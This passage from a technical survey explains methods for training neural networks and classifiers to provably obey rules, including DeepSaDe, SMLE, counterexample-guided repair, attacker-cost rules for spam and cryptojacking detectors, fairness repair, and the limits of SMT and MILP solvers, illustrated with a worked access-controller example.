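The weights 2, −1 and 5 with b = −4 meet it exactly, since 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. A fully authenticated user who asks for full rights scores f(1, 1) = 3 + 5 − 4 = 4 and gets in. The user with a = 0.5 and s = 0.6 scores 0.2 and also gets in.

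Without the copy of s, the last layer could not tell weakly authenticated users from others, so the solver would have to keep f at or below zero throughout the latent box, and the system would admit nobody.

### One round of training, and how the proof gets lost

DeepSaDe starts from an ordinary random network and asks Z3 for any last layer that satisfies the rule. Then, for each batch of training examples, it goes through these steps:

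1. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss, and the latent box for the current hidden layers.
2. Check a fixed number of points along the last layer's gradient step, from the farthest to the nearest, and take the first that satisfies the rule.
3. If none does, pose a MaxSMT problem in a box next to the current weights, as in SaDe.
4. If that has no solution either, restart: go to the next batch and flip the signs of the last layer's gradient at random.
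5. Once there is a valid last layer, measure the network on validation data and save it if it is the best so far.
6. Update the hidden layers by gradient descent.

The line search in step 2 is there for speed, since checking a few candidates is quicker than searching a region.

DeepSaDe saves the network before updating the hidden layer because the update changes the latent box that the proof relies on. Suppose a gradient step moves the offset in h₁ from −0.5 to −0.4. Now h₁ can reach 1.6, the bound becomes 3.2 + 1 − 4 = +0.2, and the proof fails. The controller still obeys the rule, since its highest score among weakly authenticated users is −2.2, at (1, 0.2), but DeepSaDe cannot detect this because it checks only the box. The finished network is therefore always a copy saved before a hidden-layer update.

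The next round has to repair the proof, but the gradient may not help. Suppose the batch contains only the user with a = 0.3 and s = 0.3, whom the system should admit and who now has h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0. Gradient descent raises w₁, w₃ and b to increase this user's score. The rule is now 1.6w₁ + 0.2w₃ + b ≤ 0, but the left-hand side is already 0.2, and raising any of the three increases it further, so both the line search and MaxSMT fail.

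The only remaining option is to restart. Goyal and colleagues let each weight move by at most 0.1 in all their experiments. With that limit, the left-hand side can fall far enough only if the random signs allow both w₁ and b to decrease, which lowers it by up to 0.26. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, one restart in four succeeds on average. Fully reversing the gradient, as SaDe does, would have worked immediately here, but random signs give DeepSaDe more directions to try when a reversal also fails.

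The hidden-layer update uses only the ordinary loss, which has no term to shrink the latent box. Adding a term for the box's width, as in certified training, could shrink it.

### Five rules

Goyal and colleagues tested DeepSaDe on five tasks, and published the results at the AAAI conference in 2024:

- *Household expenses.* Predict five kinds of expense. Their sum must not exceed the household's income, and spending on going out must not exceed 5 per cent of it.
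- *Loans.* Approve or refuse a loan. Anyone with an income below $5,000 and no credit history must get a refusal.
- *Songs.* Assign one of five genres. A Beatles song must be rock or pop.
- *Four digits.* Report which digits appear in a sequence of four MNIST images. The reported digits must add up to more than 10.
- *Sushi.* Given how someone ranks six kinds of sushi, predict how they rank four others. The output must be a proper ranking, with one kind in each place.

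The comparison networks had either a penalty or no rule. Two of the penalties were established ones, semantic loss and semantic-based regularisation (SBR). For the first three tasks, Goyal and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to look for counterexamples within 0.1 of each data point, but Marabou couldn't handle the rules for the other two. "Exact" in the table means the network got the whole set of digits, or the whole ranking, right.

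| Task | Training | Constraint accuracy | Points with a nearby counterexample | Predictive performance | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | squared error 38.4 | 102,341 |
| | penalty | 93.5% | 97% | squared error 30.5 | 227 |
| Loans | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | 80.0% correct | 447 |
| | semantic loss | 100% | 0.2% | 80.2% correct | 45 |
| | SBR | 100% | 0.2% | 80.0% correct | 45 |
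| Songs | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | 80.1% correct | 6,580 |
| | semantic loss | 99.97% | 42% | 82.5% correct | 101 |
| | SBR | 99.97% | 29% | 76.5% correct | 196 |
| Four digits | DeepSaDe | 100% | – | 6.6% exact | 227,928 |
| | no rule | 88.0% | – | 23.9% exact | 3,215 |
| Sushi | DeepSaDe | 100% | – | 11.1% exact | 17,586 |
| | semantic loss | 100% | – | 4.1% exact | 298 |
| | no rule | 0.04% | – | 0.01% exact | 48 |

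A network with high constraint accuracy can still break the rule on nearby inputs. On the expenses task, the penalty-trained network kept the rule for 93.5 per cent of households, but a small change to the inputs could make it break the rule for 97 per cent of households. On the songs, a network broke the rule for about one song in 3,000, but 42 per cent of songs had a counterexample nearby.

These penalties are weak baselines, though, because they apply the rule only at the training examples. The methods of Fischer and colleagues and of Flinkow and colleagues search near those examples for inputs that violate the rule. Certified training would have been a fairer comparison. The loan rule covers a box of inputs (a range for each feature) and places a linear requirement on the output, so gradient descent on an interval bound could have aimed for the same guarantee without a solver.

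Goyal and colleagues describe DeepSaDe's expense predictions as slightly worse than the penalty's, but its squared error is 26 per cent higher. Of the 41,417 households, 35,317 already break one of the rules in the recorded figures, and the error is measured only on test households from the remaining 15 per cent or so. Leaving the others out is reasonable, because no one knows what the right prediction would be for a household whose true expenses break a rule. In training, though, fitting the labels of the 85 per cent that break a rule conflicts with satisfying the rules.

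Training with DeepSaDe took roughly 10 to 500 times as long as with the baselines. The expenses network needed 28 hours and the digits network 63. The gap can be even wider per pass through the data. On the expenses task, DeepSaDe made five passes and the penalty method ten, so each DeepSaDe pass took about 900 times as long. Goyal and colleagues argue that a week of training is acceptable for a safe vehicle, which is reasonable for a network that someone trains once and uses for years. The bigger concern is that these networks are tiny, so the method may scale poorly to larger ones.

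### When the guarantee leaves nothing to learn

DeepSaDe's accuracy on the digits fell to little more than a quarter of the unconstrained network's. The latent box is probably part of the reason. The four images have 3,136 pixels in total, and interval propagation produces very wide limits from so many inputs. The reported digits must add up to more than 10 at every point of that box, including points that no images could produce. The network can easily ensure this by always reporting some large digits, whether or not they appear in the images.

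The sushi result has a different explanation, which is that the rule rules out any learning because the network's outputs vary continuously with the latent point z. The network has 16 outputs, arranged as a table of four kinds by four places, and a positive output means that this kind has that place. The rule requires exactly one positive output in each row and each column, for every z in the latent box.

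Suppose the network ranked salmon first for one person and tuna first for another. Along the straight line through the latent box from the first person's features to the second's, the output for "salmon first" starts positive and ends at zero or below, so it must fall to zero somewhere. At that point the rule requires another kind to have a positive output for first place. Because outputs change continuously, that output was already positive slightly earlier on the line, where salmon's was still positive too. Two kinds shared first place there, which breaks the rule.

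So any network that meets the rule in this form gives everyone the same ranking. DeepSaDe's 11.1 per cent is therefore how often people's tastes matched the one fixed order in each trained network. The semantic-loss network did no better than chance (one in 24, or 4.2 per cent). Goyal and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that DeepSaDe learns more stably than a heavy penalty does. It is better evidence that a rule can be provable for all inputs and still be the wrong way to express what people want. If the rule had required only that the system's final answer be a proper ranking, with the answer computed as the best-scoring order, the network could have given different people different rankings.

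The other tasks don't have this problem. A Beatles song may count as both rock and pop at the point where the network switches between them, and a loan score can cross from refusal to approval outside the condition region.

### Limits of the latent box and of the solver

In the controller, a loose box makes the solver's constraint stricter than necessary. With weights 2, −1 and 5 and b = −4, the bound on a weakly authenticated user's score is 0, while the true maximum is −2.4. The constraint is therefore too strict by 2.4, which denies access to some users whom the rule doesn't cover. For example, someone with a = 0.5 and s = 0.5 scores −0.5 and can't get in.

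Much of that slack is avoidable, because it arises from DeepSaDe computing the latent box over the whole domain and only then applying P. If it restricted the inputs to s ≤ 0.2 first, h₁ could reach only 0.7, b = −2.4 would be enough, and the same user would get in with a score of 1.1. This works when P is a simple limit on some inputs. Goyal and colleagues call their bounds "very wide" and suggest tighter ones as future work.

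DeepSaDe's guarantee also holds only within a set domain. By default, DeepSaDe takes each input's range from its lowest and highest values in the training data, so the proof doesn't cover a household richer than any in the data. Someone who needs the guarantee should set the ranges by hand. P must also refer to inputs by name. The rule "If an object comes in front of the car, stop" can't be written this way when the input is a camera image, because no pixel stands for "object", and recognising one is itself a prediction that can be wrong. Goyal and colleagues exclude such rules.

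Rules that compare two inputs also fit the method poorly. For example, the cryptojacking rule requires that increasing the number of web workers never lower the suspicion score. Two web pages that differ only in this count have closely related hidden features, but the latent box lets those features vary independently. To satisfy the rule for every pair of points in the box, the last layer would have to ignore the hidden features and use only the copied count.

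The networks had three hidden layers of at most 50 units, and the last hidden layer had 10 to 14. They were this small mainly because of Z3. The formula it has to solve multiplies unknown weights by features that range over a box, and general methods for eliminating "for all" from such formulas can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Goyal and colleagues used Z3 because MILP solvers don't accept "for all" over continuous variables.

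For linear rules there is a way round this, which specialists in robust optimisation use routinely. Replace each feature's contribution by its worst case. In the controller, introduce three new unknowns and require

$$t_1\ge 0,\; t_1\ge 1.5w_1,\quad t_2\ge 0,\; t_2\ge w_2,\quad t_3\ge 0,\; t_3\ge 0.2w_3,\quad t_1+t_2+t_3+b\le 0$$

These seven rows have a solution exactly when the rule holds on the whole latent box, whatever the signs of the weights. They contain no "for all" quantifier, so an ordinary MILP solver can handle them. A last layer with n features needs about 2n rows for each such rule, whereas listing the corners of the latent box would take $2^n$.

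This bears on the hope Ashok and colleagues expressed in 2022. GDSolver's own solver could have enforced this rule for every input, with certainty rather than just some probability, if they had added a skip connection and seven rows. The logic solver is still needed for rules such as the Beatles one, where "rock or pop" may hold for different reasons at different points of the box.

### Since 2024

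Researchers have cited DeepSaDe but do not seem to have scaled it up. Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2024), in *Constraints as Alternative Learning Objective in Deep Learning*, note that its solver sets only the final layer. They instead train a whole network, replacing the usual loss with constraints, such as that the correct class must get a probability above 0.65 and every other class one below 0.1. Whenever a prediction breaks a constraint, the training step pushes that output up or down. On CIFAR-10 the network met 97.3 per cent of the constraints on test images, against 83.4 per cent after ordinary training, with the same accuracy of about 88 per cent. The method uses no solver and gives no guarantee for unseen inputs. The 97.3 per cent figure also makes the network look better than it is, because a misclassified image can still meet eight of its ten constraints.

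Kong and colleagues also cite DeepSaDe but return to gradient descent on bounds. *SMLE* (2024) trains extra models that compute lower and upper bounds on the hidden features. It belongs with the counterexample methods in the next section.

Most newer work corrects the network's output without constraining the weights. In the controller, a constraint layer would replace f with min(f, 0) whenever s ≤ 0.2. The controller would then refuse every weakly authenticated user, regardless of what the hidden layers compute, and the guarantee needs neither bounds nor a solver. This is the same simple repair that matched SaDe on the song and loan tasks, except that the network can train with the layer in place and adapt to it.

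As a result, the objection that nobody knows how to repair a household's expenses is now much weaker. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a trainable layer that enforces any number of linear constraints at once, including constraints that change with the input, such as a limit set by income. It proves that the constraints hold for all inputs and that the layer doesn't reduce the range of functions the network can approximate. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) handles the same kind of constraint without iterative calculation, and reports negligible computational overhead per prediction compared with running the network. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles non-linear constraints by correcting the output in repeated small steps.

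A solver can also correct a network's outputs after training. In one set-up in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), an ordinary network trains without the rule, and a repair step then replaces its outputs with ones guaranteed to satisfy the rule. Training is as quick as usual, but the repair adds computation to every prediction. DeepSaDe uses its solver only during training, and the network it produces needs no correction when it runs.

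## Finding counterexamples and correcting the weights

A few inputs can be enough to make a network obey a rule everywhere, as the single row at (1, 0.2) was for the access controller. The difficulty is knowing which inputs to use. Counterexample-guided training leaves that choice to a search:

1. Train the network, or take one that someone has already trained.
2. Search the condition region for a counterexample.
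3. If there is one, add it to a list and change the weights so that the rule holds at every input on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search proves that no counterexample is left.

The idea comes from program synthesis, where it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). One tool generates a program, another searches for an input on which the program fails, and the first tool uses the failures to generate the next program.

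For the access controller, a search for the worst violation returns (1, 0.2), where the score is 0.3. The smallest correction in straight-line distance changes the last layer from (2, −1, −0.3) to about (1.90, −1.11, −0.44). The next search proves that no counterexample remains, so the seven corners never need to be listed.

The loop also avoids multiplying unknown weights by unknown inputs, because it keeps the weights fixed while searching for inputs and the listed inputs fixed while correcting the weights.

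### When the loop ends, and when it doesn't

The loop ends in a proof only if its last search was guaranteed to find a counterexample if one existed. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, call such a search a verifier. A falsifier, such as the PGD attack, may be much faster but can miss counterexamples. The proof applies only to the weights that the last search examined.

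The loop may also run forever. Suppose that only the controller's final constant b can change, and that the search always returns a request whose score is half the highest in the condition region. The highest score is 0.3 at first, so the search returns a request that scores 0.15, and the correction lowers b by 0.15. The highest score is now 0.15. Each later correction also halves the highest score, so it never reaches zero. After ten rounds the controller still breaks the rule by about 0.0003.

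If the search returned the worst request instead, one correction would be enough. If each correction had to leave a margin, bringing the score at the counterexample down to −0.01, it would lower b by more than 0.01, and the loop would end within 30 rounds.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. They also show that it may never end for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs, or when the search may return any counterexample instead of the worst one. They leave open the usual case, a whole network where each input lies within a fixed range. Earlier termination proofs from program synthesis don't apply because they rely on there being a finite number of possible inputs.

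In their experiments on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and an MNIST network, repair was consistently faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample it found. Searching for the worst counterexample often reduced the number of repair rounds, but each search took longer. Falsifiers could save much more time, provided that a verifier took over once they stopped finding counterexamples.

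### Building the bounds into the network

Verifying a deep network again after every correction can take a long time. Matteo Francobaldi and Michele Lombardi avoid this in *SMLE*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, by changing the network so that it is easy to verify. They add two simple functions, l(x) and u(x), which give each feature a lower and an upper limit. If a feature falls outside its limits, the network clips it to the nearer one before passing it to the last layer:

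$$\bar z = \max\big(l(x),\, \min(u(x),\, z(x))\big), \qquad f(x) = W\bar z + b$$

Here z(x) lists the features that the hidden layers compute. In DeepSaDe, the bounds on these features are derived from the hidden weights, so they change whenever the weights do. In SMLE, the network enforces the bounds, so they hold whatever the hidden layers compute.

The search can therefore ignore the hidden layers. It looks for an input x that satisfies P, and clipped features between l(x) and u(x), that together make the last layer's output break C. If no such pair exists, the network obeys the rule. The network may still obey the rule when the search finds a pair, because the hidden layers might never produce those features for that input, so the loop sometimes corrects a network that needed no correction.

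The correction is the smallest change to the last layer, in squared distance, that makes the rule hold for the clipped features on the list. For linear rules, finding this change is a quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly.

Correcting the weights for a weak counterexample can be wasted effort, so Francobaldi and Lombardi search for strong ones. They measure a counterexample's strength by how far the output would have to shift to satisfy the rule. For linear rules, they simplify this distance to the total amount by which the output violates the inequalities, and use a MILP solver to find the input and clipped features that maximise that total.

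During training, the program does one search and one correction after every step of gradient descent, so that the hidden layers can adapt to a last layer that is at least close to obeying the rule. Once ordinary training has converged, the program repeats the search and correction without any more gradient descent. This final projection ends either when a search finds no counterexample, which proves that the network obeys the rule, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds and reports failure.

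Francobaldi and Lombardi haven't analysed in detail when the projection converges. For linear rules and linear limits on a bounded domain, it would have to end if the program kept every counterexample and the solver always returned a corner of the search region, because there are finitely many corners and none could come up twice. But the program keeps only a fixed number of counterexamples and discards the oldest, so a correction may bring back a violation that an earlier one removed. This can prevent the projection from ending, but it can't produce a false proof, because the last search still covers the whole condition region.

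### The access controller with clipped features

Suppose we clip h₁ to the range from 0 to 0.5 + s and h₂ to the range from 0 to 1. Neither feature can leave its range, so the clipping doesn't change the controller at first.

In the condition region s is at most 0.2, so the clipped h₁ is at most 0.7. With last-layer weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, −1) and b = −0.3, the search finds the highest score at the clipped point (0.7, 0), where it is 1.1. No request produces those features, but the search can't know that. The correction therefore has to satisfy

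$$0.7w_1 + b \le 0$$

The smallest change takes (w₁, b) from (2, −0.3) to about (1.483, −1.038) and leaves w₂ unchanged, because h₂ is zero at this point. The highest score the search can now find is 0, so the loop ends after one correction. A fully authenticated administrator still gets in, with f(1, 1) ≈ 1.19.

This was a strong counterexample. If the search had returned the clipped point (0.2, 0), where the score is 0.1, the correction would have lowered the highest score from 1.1 to only 0.99.

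The user with a = 0.5 and s = 0.6 now scores about −0.15 and can't get in. No choice of last layer would help, because this user has h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0, and the limits allow a weakly authenticated user to have the same features. Changing the limits would help, and gradient descent can do this because it trains them along with the rest of the network. With an upper limit of 2s on h₁, h₁ is at most 0.4 for weakly authenticated users. The weights 2 and −1 with b = −0.8 then satisfy the rule, and the same user gets in with a score of 0.4. For the request (1, 0.2), the clipping now reduces h₁ from 0.7 to 0.4.

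The limits have to depend on the input for this to work. Suppose both limits were constant and confined every request to the box [0, 0.7] × [0, 1]. The rule would require f ≤ 0 throughout that box for weakly authenticated users, but everyone else's features would be in the same box, so the controller would deny every request. With constant limits, the proof can succeed only if the network meets C on every input, including those the rule doesn't cover.

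### What SMLE achieved

Francobaldi and Lombardi tested the method on three kinds of task:

- *Synthetic regression.* Nine networks' worth of tasks asked for powers of the sum of two to eight inputs. Each came with six randomly generated rules, in which linear inequalities on the inputs imply linear inequalities on the outputs.
- *Forecasting.* The network predicts the next four values of a time series from the last eight. Consecutive predictions must not differ by more than a set limit, which comes from the jumps in the series itself. There were 25 series with three limits each.
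- *Multi-label classification.* The network gives each item any number of labels but must never combine certain pairs, chosen because they are rare in the data. There were five data sets with three lists of forbidden pairs each.

The experiments used one SMLE network for each task and rule, 144 in all. The final projection succeeded every time, so every network came with a proof that it satisfies its rule. The projection needed to keep only one counterexample at a time for the linear rules and ten for the forbidden pairs.

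One comparison method corrected the training labels to satisfy the rule and then trained an ordinary network. On the hardest synthetic rules, these networks broke the rule on more than half of the test examples. The other method trained an ordinary network and replaced each prediction with the nearest allowed one. Like SMLE, this guarantees that predictions satisfy the rule. But each correction requires solving a hard combinatorial problem, so on the most demanding label rules this method made prediction about 8,000 times slower, compared with about twice as slow for SMLE.

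SMLE was usually slightly less accurate than its competitors, though it was more accurate in some of the label tasks. In forecasting, its average R² was 0.958, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The real series rarely or never exceeded the forecasting limits, so it is no surprise that the loss of accuracy there was small. Each network was trained only once per task and rule, so the effect of chance on these results is unknown.

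According to the extended version of *SMLE*, the networks were small, with at most 96 units per layer, and all the experiments ran on a computer with an Apple M3 Pro chip. Francobaldi and Lombardi describe the computational burden of training as noticeable but give no times. The size of the search and correction depends on the number of features and on the limit functions, so adding hidden layers should add little to it, but widening the last hidden layer would increase it.

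The forecasting and label experiments used constant limits, which did no harm because the rules applied to every input. The synthetic rules had conditions, but in a separate comparison constant limits gave an average R² of 0.814 and linear limits 0.819. Distinguishing covered inputs from uncovered ones therefore improved the fit very little for these random rules, though it would matter more for a rule like the access controller's.

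The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. The controller shows how little it takes to lose it: with the corrected weights rounded to 1.483 and −1.038, the score at (0.7, 0) is +0.0001 and the proof fails. (The controller itself still obeys the rule comfortably, with a highest score of about −0.8 in the condition region.)

MILP solvers accept solutions that break a constraint by up to a tiny tolerance, so Francobaldi and Lombardi make the correction stricter than the rule by that tolerance. This was crucial for the forbidden pairs, but they found they could omit it for linear rules. They leave rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic to future work.

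### Rules for security classifiers

SMLE doesn't handle rules that compare two inputs, such as the rule about web workers. Chen and colleagues built their method for such rules, and they derive the rules from what an attacker can afford to change.

For instance, a study of 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum found that accounts with names of at most four characters sold for $1,598 on average, and those with longer names for $298. Accounts with more followers also cost more. The study's spam detector must therefore never treat an account as less suspicious because its name is longer or because it has fewer followers, so that an attacker has to pay to get a lower score.

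Changing the number of tweets, by contrast, costs almost nothing. They call such features low-cost and set five kinds of rule:

- *Monotonicity.* Increasing a chosen feature never lowers the score (or never raises it).
- *Stability.* Changing one chosen feature, by any amount, moves the score by at most a constant c.
- *High confidence.* If the classifier gives an input at least a 98 per cent probability of being malicious, changing a low-cost feature can't make it look harmless.
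- *Redundancy.* To evade a high-confidence detection, an attacker has to change low-cost features from more than one group.
- *Small neighbourhood.* Small changes to all the features together move the score only a little.

Writing F for the score, g(F) for the probability it stands for and J for the low-cost features an attacker may change, the high-confidence rule is

$$\forall x, x':\; \big(x_i = x'_i \text{ for every } i \notin J \text{ and } g(F(x)) \ge 0.98\big) \Rightarrow F(x') \ge 0$$

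The classifier is a list of if-then clauses, each of which adds a number to a page's score when its conditions hold. A clause might add −1.99 if the page doesn't use WebAssembly (a technology for running code fast in a browser) and has at most one web worker. A page counts as malicious if its score is at least zero.

Since the score depends only on which thresholds an input passes, a list of yes-or-no variables can describe any input. A second list describes the input to compare it with. The integer-programming solver Gurobi then either finds a pair of inputs that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

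Suppose the solver finds the earlier violation, where a page with one web worker scores higher than the same page with three. If the clauses that apply to the first page add up to R₁ and those that apply to the second add up to R₂, the new constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂. This constraint applies to every pair of pages that triggers the same clauses, not just the pair the solver returned. The program then retrains by gradient descent on a smoothed version of the classifier, moving the weights back to the nearest ones that satisfy all the constraints so far. Once the solver finds no more violations, the program adds the clauses from another decision tree to improve accuracy and starts correcting again.

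Chen and colleagues state that this procedure always ends, though it may end by reporting failure. Counting the combinations of clauses doesn't by itself prove that it ends, because training can change the conditions in the clauses. If the conditions stayed fixed, there would be finitely many combinations and so finitely many constraints to add. The procedure found a classifier in all 15 of their experiments.

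The table compares some of these classifiers with XGBoost, a standard method for building ensembles of decision trees, trained without rules.

| Data | Training | Malicious cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking (4,000 web pages) | no rule | 100% | 0.3% |
| | four rules together | 100% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts (40,000 accounts) | no rule | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| | monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
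| | five rules together | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Spam links (422,672 links) | no rule | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| | high confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |

Chen and colleagues call the loss in performance modest. That is fair for the spam accounts but less obvious for cryptojacking, because most web pages are harmless and a detector that wrongly flags 3.2 per cent of them instead of 0.3 per cent produces more than ten times as many false alarms.

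Removing low-cost features would also stop attackers from exploiting them, but for the spam links, a tree ensemble of the same capacity without them caught only 79.9 per cent of malicious cases. Under the high-confidence rule, the classifier can still use these features, but they can't overturn a confident classification.

When monotonicity is the only requirement, XGBoost's built-in option for enforcing it is a better choice than the loop. With that option, XGBoost caught 86.7 per cent of the spam accounts with 2.7 per cent false alarms, and both figures are better than the loop's. The loop is useful for rules that no such option covers, and for enforcing several rules at once.

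Training took a median of 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for the spam accounts and three days for the spam links, compared with one minute for XGBoost without rules. The exact solver check relies on the simple structure of these classifiers, which aren't deep networks. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks with DL2's penalty. An attack found counterexamples for all of these networks on the spam links and for most on the other data. Where it found none, it remained unknown whether the network satisfied the rules.

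*DeepProv* (2025) repairs networks, including deep malware detectors, by adjusting selected units, and tests the results on the malware data sets Cuckoo and Ember as well as on images. On MNIST, its repairs raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 3.5 to 73.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than a percentage point. Repairs made for one attack often gave partial protection against others, but these tests used known attacks and do not prove that the repaired networks are robust.

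### Proving a repair

A repair with a narrower goal can come with a proof even for a deep network. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained network that treats similar people differently, for example by refusing someone a loan it would have granted had they been of another gender. The repair method, ProF, uses a list of people treated this way. For each person x on the list, S(x) is the set of all inputs that differ from x in the sensitive attributes, such as gender, and otherwise match x exactly or within a small tolerance. ProF has to produce a network that makes the same decision for every input in S(x).

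Earlier methods collected pairs of similar people with different outcomes and trained the network to treat each pair alike. This leaves the rest of S(x) unchecked, and the network may still treat the collected pairs differently after training. Ma and colleagues use bounds to cover all of S(x).

The method first trains the hidden layers. Interval propagation gives a box that contains the features of everyone in S(x), and gradient descent shrinks this box while an ordinary loss on a small sample of training data preserves accuracy. If the box shrank to a point, the network would give everyone in S(x) the same output. DeepSaDe's loss has no term like the one that shrinks the box.

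Gradient descent rarely gets that far, so a MILP solver then corrects the last layer. Bounding the network's output with plain intervals would force larger changes to the weights than necessary. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a small network's output over S(x) never falls below −0.6. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −1.8, while linear bounds give a tighter one of −0.96.

With linear bounds, each constraint still contains a worst case over all of S(x), multiplied by the unknown weights. Ma and colleagues use linear-programming duality to replace this worst case with a few extra variables and ordinary constraints. Since each constraint already covers every input in its set, their method doesn't need to repeatedly search for counterexamples and correct the weights. The seven rows that replaced "for all" in DeepSaDe's version of the access controller use the same principle.

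On four standard data sets, ProF removed 95.9 per cent of the unfairness measured over the full data and 93.2 per cent of that measured over the whole input space, compared with 71.4 and 72.7 per cent for the best earlier method. The paper's introduction gives ProF's figures as averages, but its abstract gives the same numbers as maximums ("up to"). The proof covers only the sets S(x) around the people on the repair list. For everyone else, the improvement was measured but not proved, and the remaining unfairness shows that the rule does not yet hold for all inputs.

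## Non-linear and disconnected constraints

The solver-based corrections in the last three sections were mostly linear, and Ashok and colleagues hoped that SMT solvers would extend their method to highly non-linear constraints. Whether they can help depends on where the non-linearity comes from. A problem can be non-linear because it multiplies unknown weights from different layers, because the network's activation functions are non-linear, or because the rule itself has a curved boundary or allows several separate regions.

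### Products of weights

Suppose training may change two of the access controller's weights at once: the weight w that the first hidden unit gives to the requested access a, and the weight u₁ that the last layer gives to that unit. They start at 1 and 2. For the request (1, 0.2), the first unit's value is now w − 0.3 (as long as that is positive), and the rest of the formula contributes −1.1. The rule therefore requires

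$$u_1(w-0.3)-1.1\le 0$$

The values u₁ = 2 and w = 0.85 satisfy this constraint exactly, and so do u₁ = 1 and w = 1.4. But halfway between them, at u₁ = 1.5 and w = 1.125, the score is 0.14 and the controller lets the user in. With linear constraints, every point between two solutions is also a solution, and linear-programming methods depend on this. If either weight is fixed, the constraint is linear in the other, which is why GDSolver changes only one layer.

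A solver can still handle a product by enclosing it between flat surfaces. Suppose u₁ may lie between 1 and 2, and w − 0.3 between 0.55 and 1.1. At the midpoint of both ranges, the product is 1.2375, but the best flat lower bound is 1.1, so the simplified problem wrongly accepts the point. Splitting the range of u₁ at 1.5 makes the bound exact there, so the solver rejects the point. A real network has many such products, and the solver may have to split the ranges of many weights.

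*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) shows how much computation this takes. The problem is to find the worst damage an attacker can do to a model by tampering with its training data. The weights depend on the tampered data, so they are unknown at every training step, and the problem contains many products of unknowns. Gurobi, the solver that GDSolver also used, accepts such problems, but the models in the experiments had one linear layer and at most 320 training examples. On a data set of 100 points, Gurobi could identify the worst attack within an hour only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. For stronger attackers, it still gave a valid upper bound on the damage. This problem is harder than solving for two layers once because it covers a whole training run, but the models were also far simpler than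 any network with a hidden layer.

### Curves in the network and in the rule

A ReLU bends at a single point, so one yes-or-no variable describes it exactly. Sigmoid and tanh, two older activation functions, are curved everywhere, so no finite set of straight pieces reproduces them. The curvature doesn't affect a solver that sets only the last layer for a list of examples, because the frozen layers turn each example into fixed numbers. It also makes little difference to interval propagation, because sigmoid and tanh never decrease, and the limits on a unit's input therefore give the limits on its output, as with ReLU.

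A curved rule is another matter. Suppose a network steers a drone with two commands, y₁ and y₂, and the motors can deliver only so much thrust in total:

$$y_1^2+y_2^2\le 1$$

The allowed outputs form a disc, which is convex because it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the hidden layers are frozen, requiring the output at a listed input to lie in the disc puts a convex quadratic constraint on the last layer's weights. A MILP solver can't take this constraint directly, but solvers for convex problems handle such constraints efficiently.

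Reversing the inequality makes the disc an obstacle that a planned position (y₁, y₂) must avoid. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both allowed, but their midpoint is the centre of the obstacle, so the allowed set is no longer convex. The difficulty is the same as with the product of two weights.

Some rules allow outputs in regions that don't touch, such as "y ≥ 2 or y ≤ −2" for a car that must pass an obstacle on one side or the other. A MILP solver can represent the choice with one yes-or-no variable, but a network's output varies continuously. If the rule covers every input, the output of a network that satisfies it must stay on the same side every time, whatever the weights, just as DeepSaDe had to output the same sushi ranking for everyone. To switch sides, the network needs an additional step whose output can jump from one region to the other.

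### What solvers can decide

For linear formulas over the real numbers, there are algorithms that always reach an answer, though they may take exponentially long.

The same is true in principle for polynomial formulas, which may multiply unknowns together. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any such formula over the real numbers, including formulas with "for all". So an algorithm can determine whether some choice of weights makes a ReLU network obey a polynomial rule on every input. But the worst-case running time of the general methods grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If it were $2^{2^n}$ steps for $n$ variables, five variables would take about 4 billion steps and six would take 18 billion billion, while a last layer with just ten features and ten outputs has 110 weights and biases. Solvers often avoid the worst case, and formulas without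 "for all" take fewer steps in theory, but DeepSaDe's networks had to be tiny even though their rules were linear.

Rules about vehicles often need sine and cosine as well, because the direction of travel determines where the vehicle ends up. No algorithm can decide every formula with sine. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so a formula with sine can express that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for every polynomial equation. Nobody has proved whether an algorithm can decide every formula with the exponential function, which sigmoid and tanh use.

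Some solvers, such as dReal, get around this by working to a tolerance δ and requiring bounds on every variable. They report either that the constraints have no solution, which is exact, or that they have one when each constraint is loosened by δ. This suits verification well, because the solver looks for a counterexample and "no solution" proves that the rule holds. In training, the solver looks for weights, and the weights it finds may break the rule by up to δ. The trainer can compensate by tightening the rule by δ beforehand.

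Ashok and colleagues were therefore right that SMT solvers accept non-linear constraints. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required, which depends heavily on how many unknowns the solver has to handle at once.

### Correcting outputs instead of weights

A constraint layer has few unknowns because the input and the network's raw output are already known when it runs. It only has to find an allowed output suitably close to the raw one. It does this for each input, so nobody has to reason about all inputs in advance. Its output can also jump between separate allowed regions.

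However, each prediction takes more computation, and the rule must concern one output at a time. For example, a layer that processes a single web page can't check whether a page with more web workers would get a higher suspicion score.

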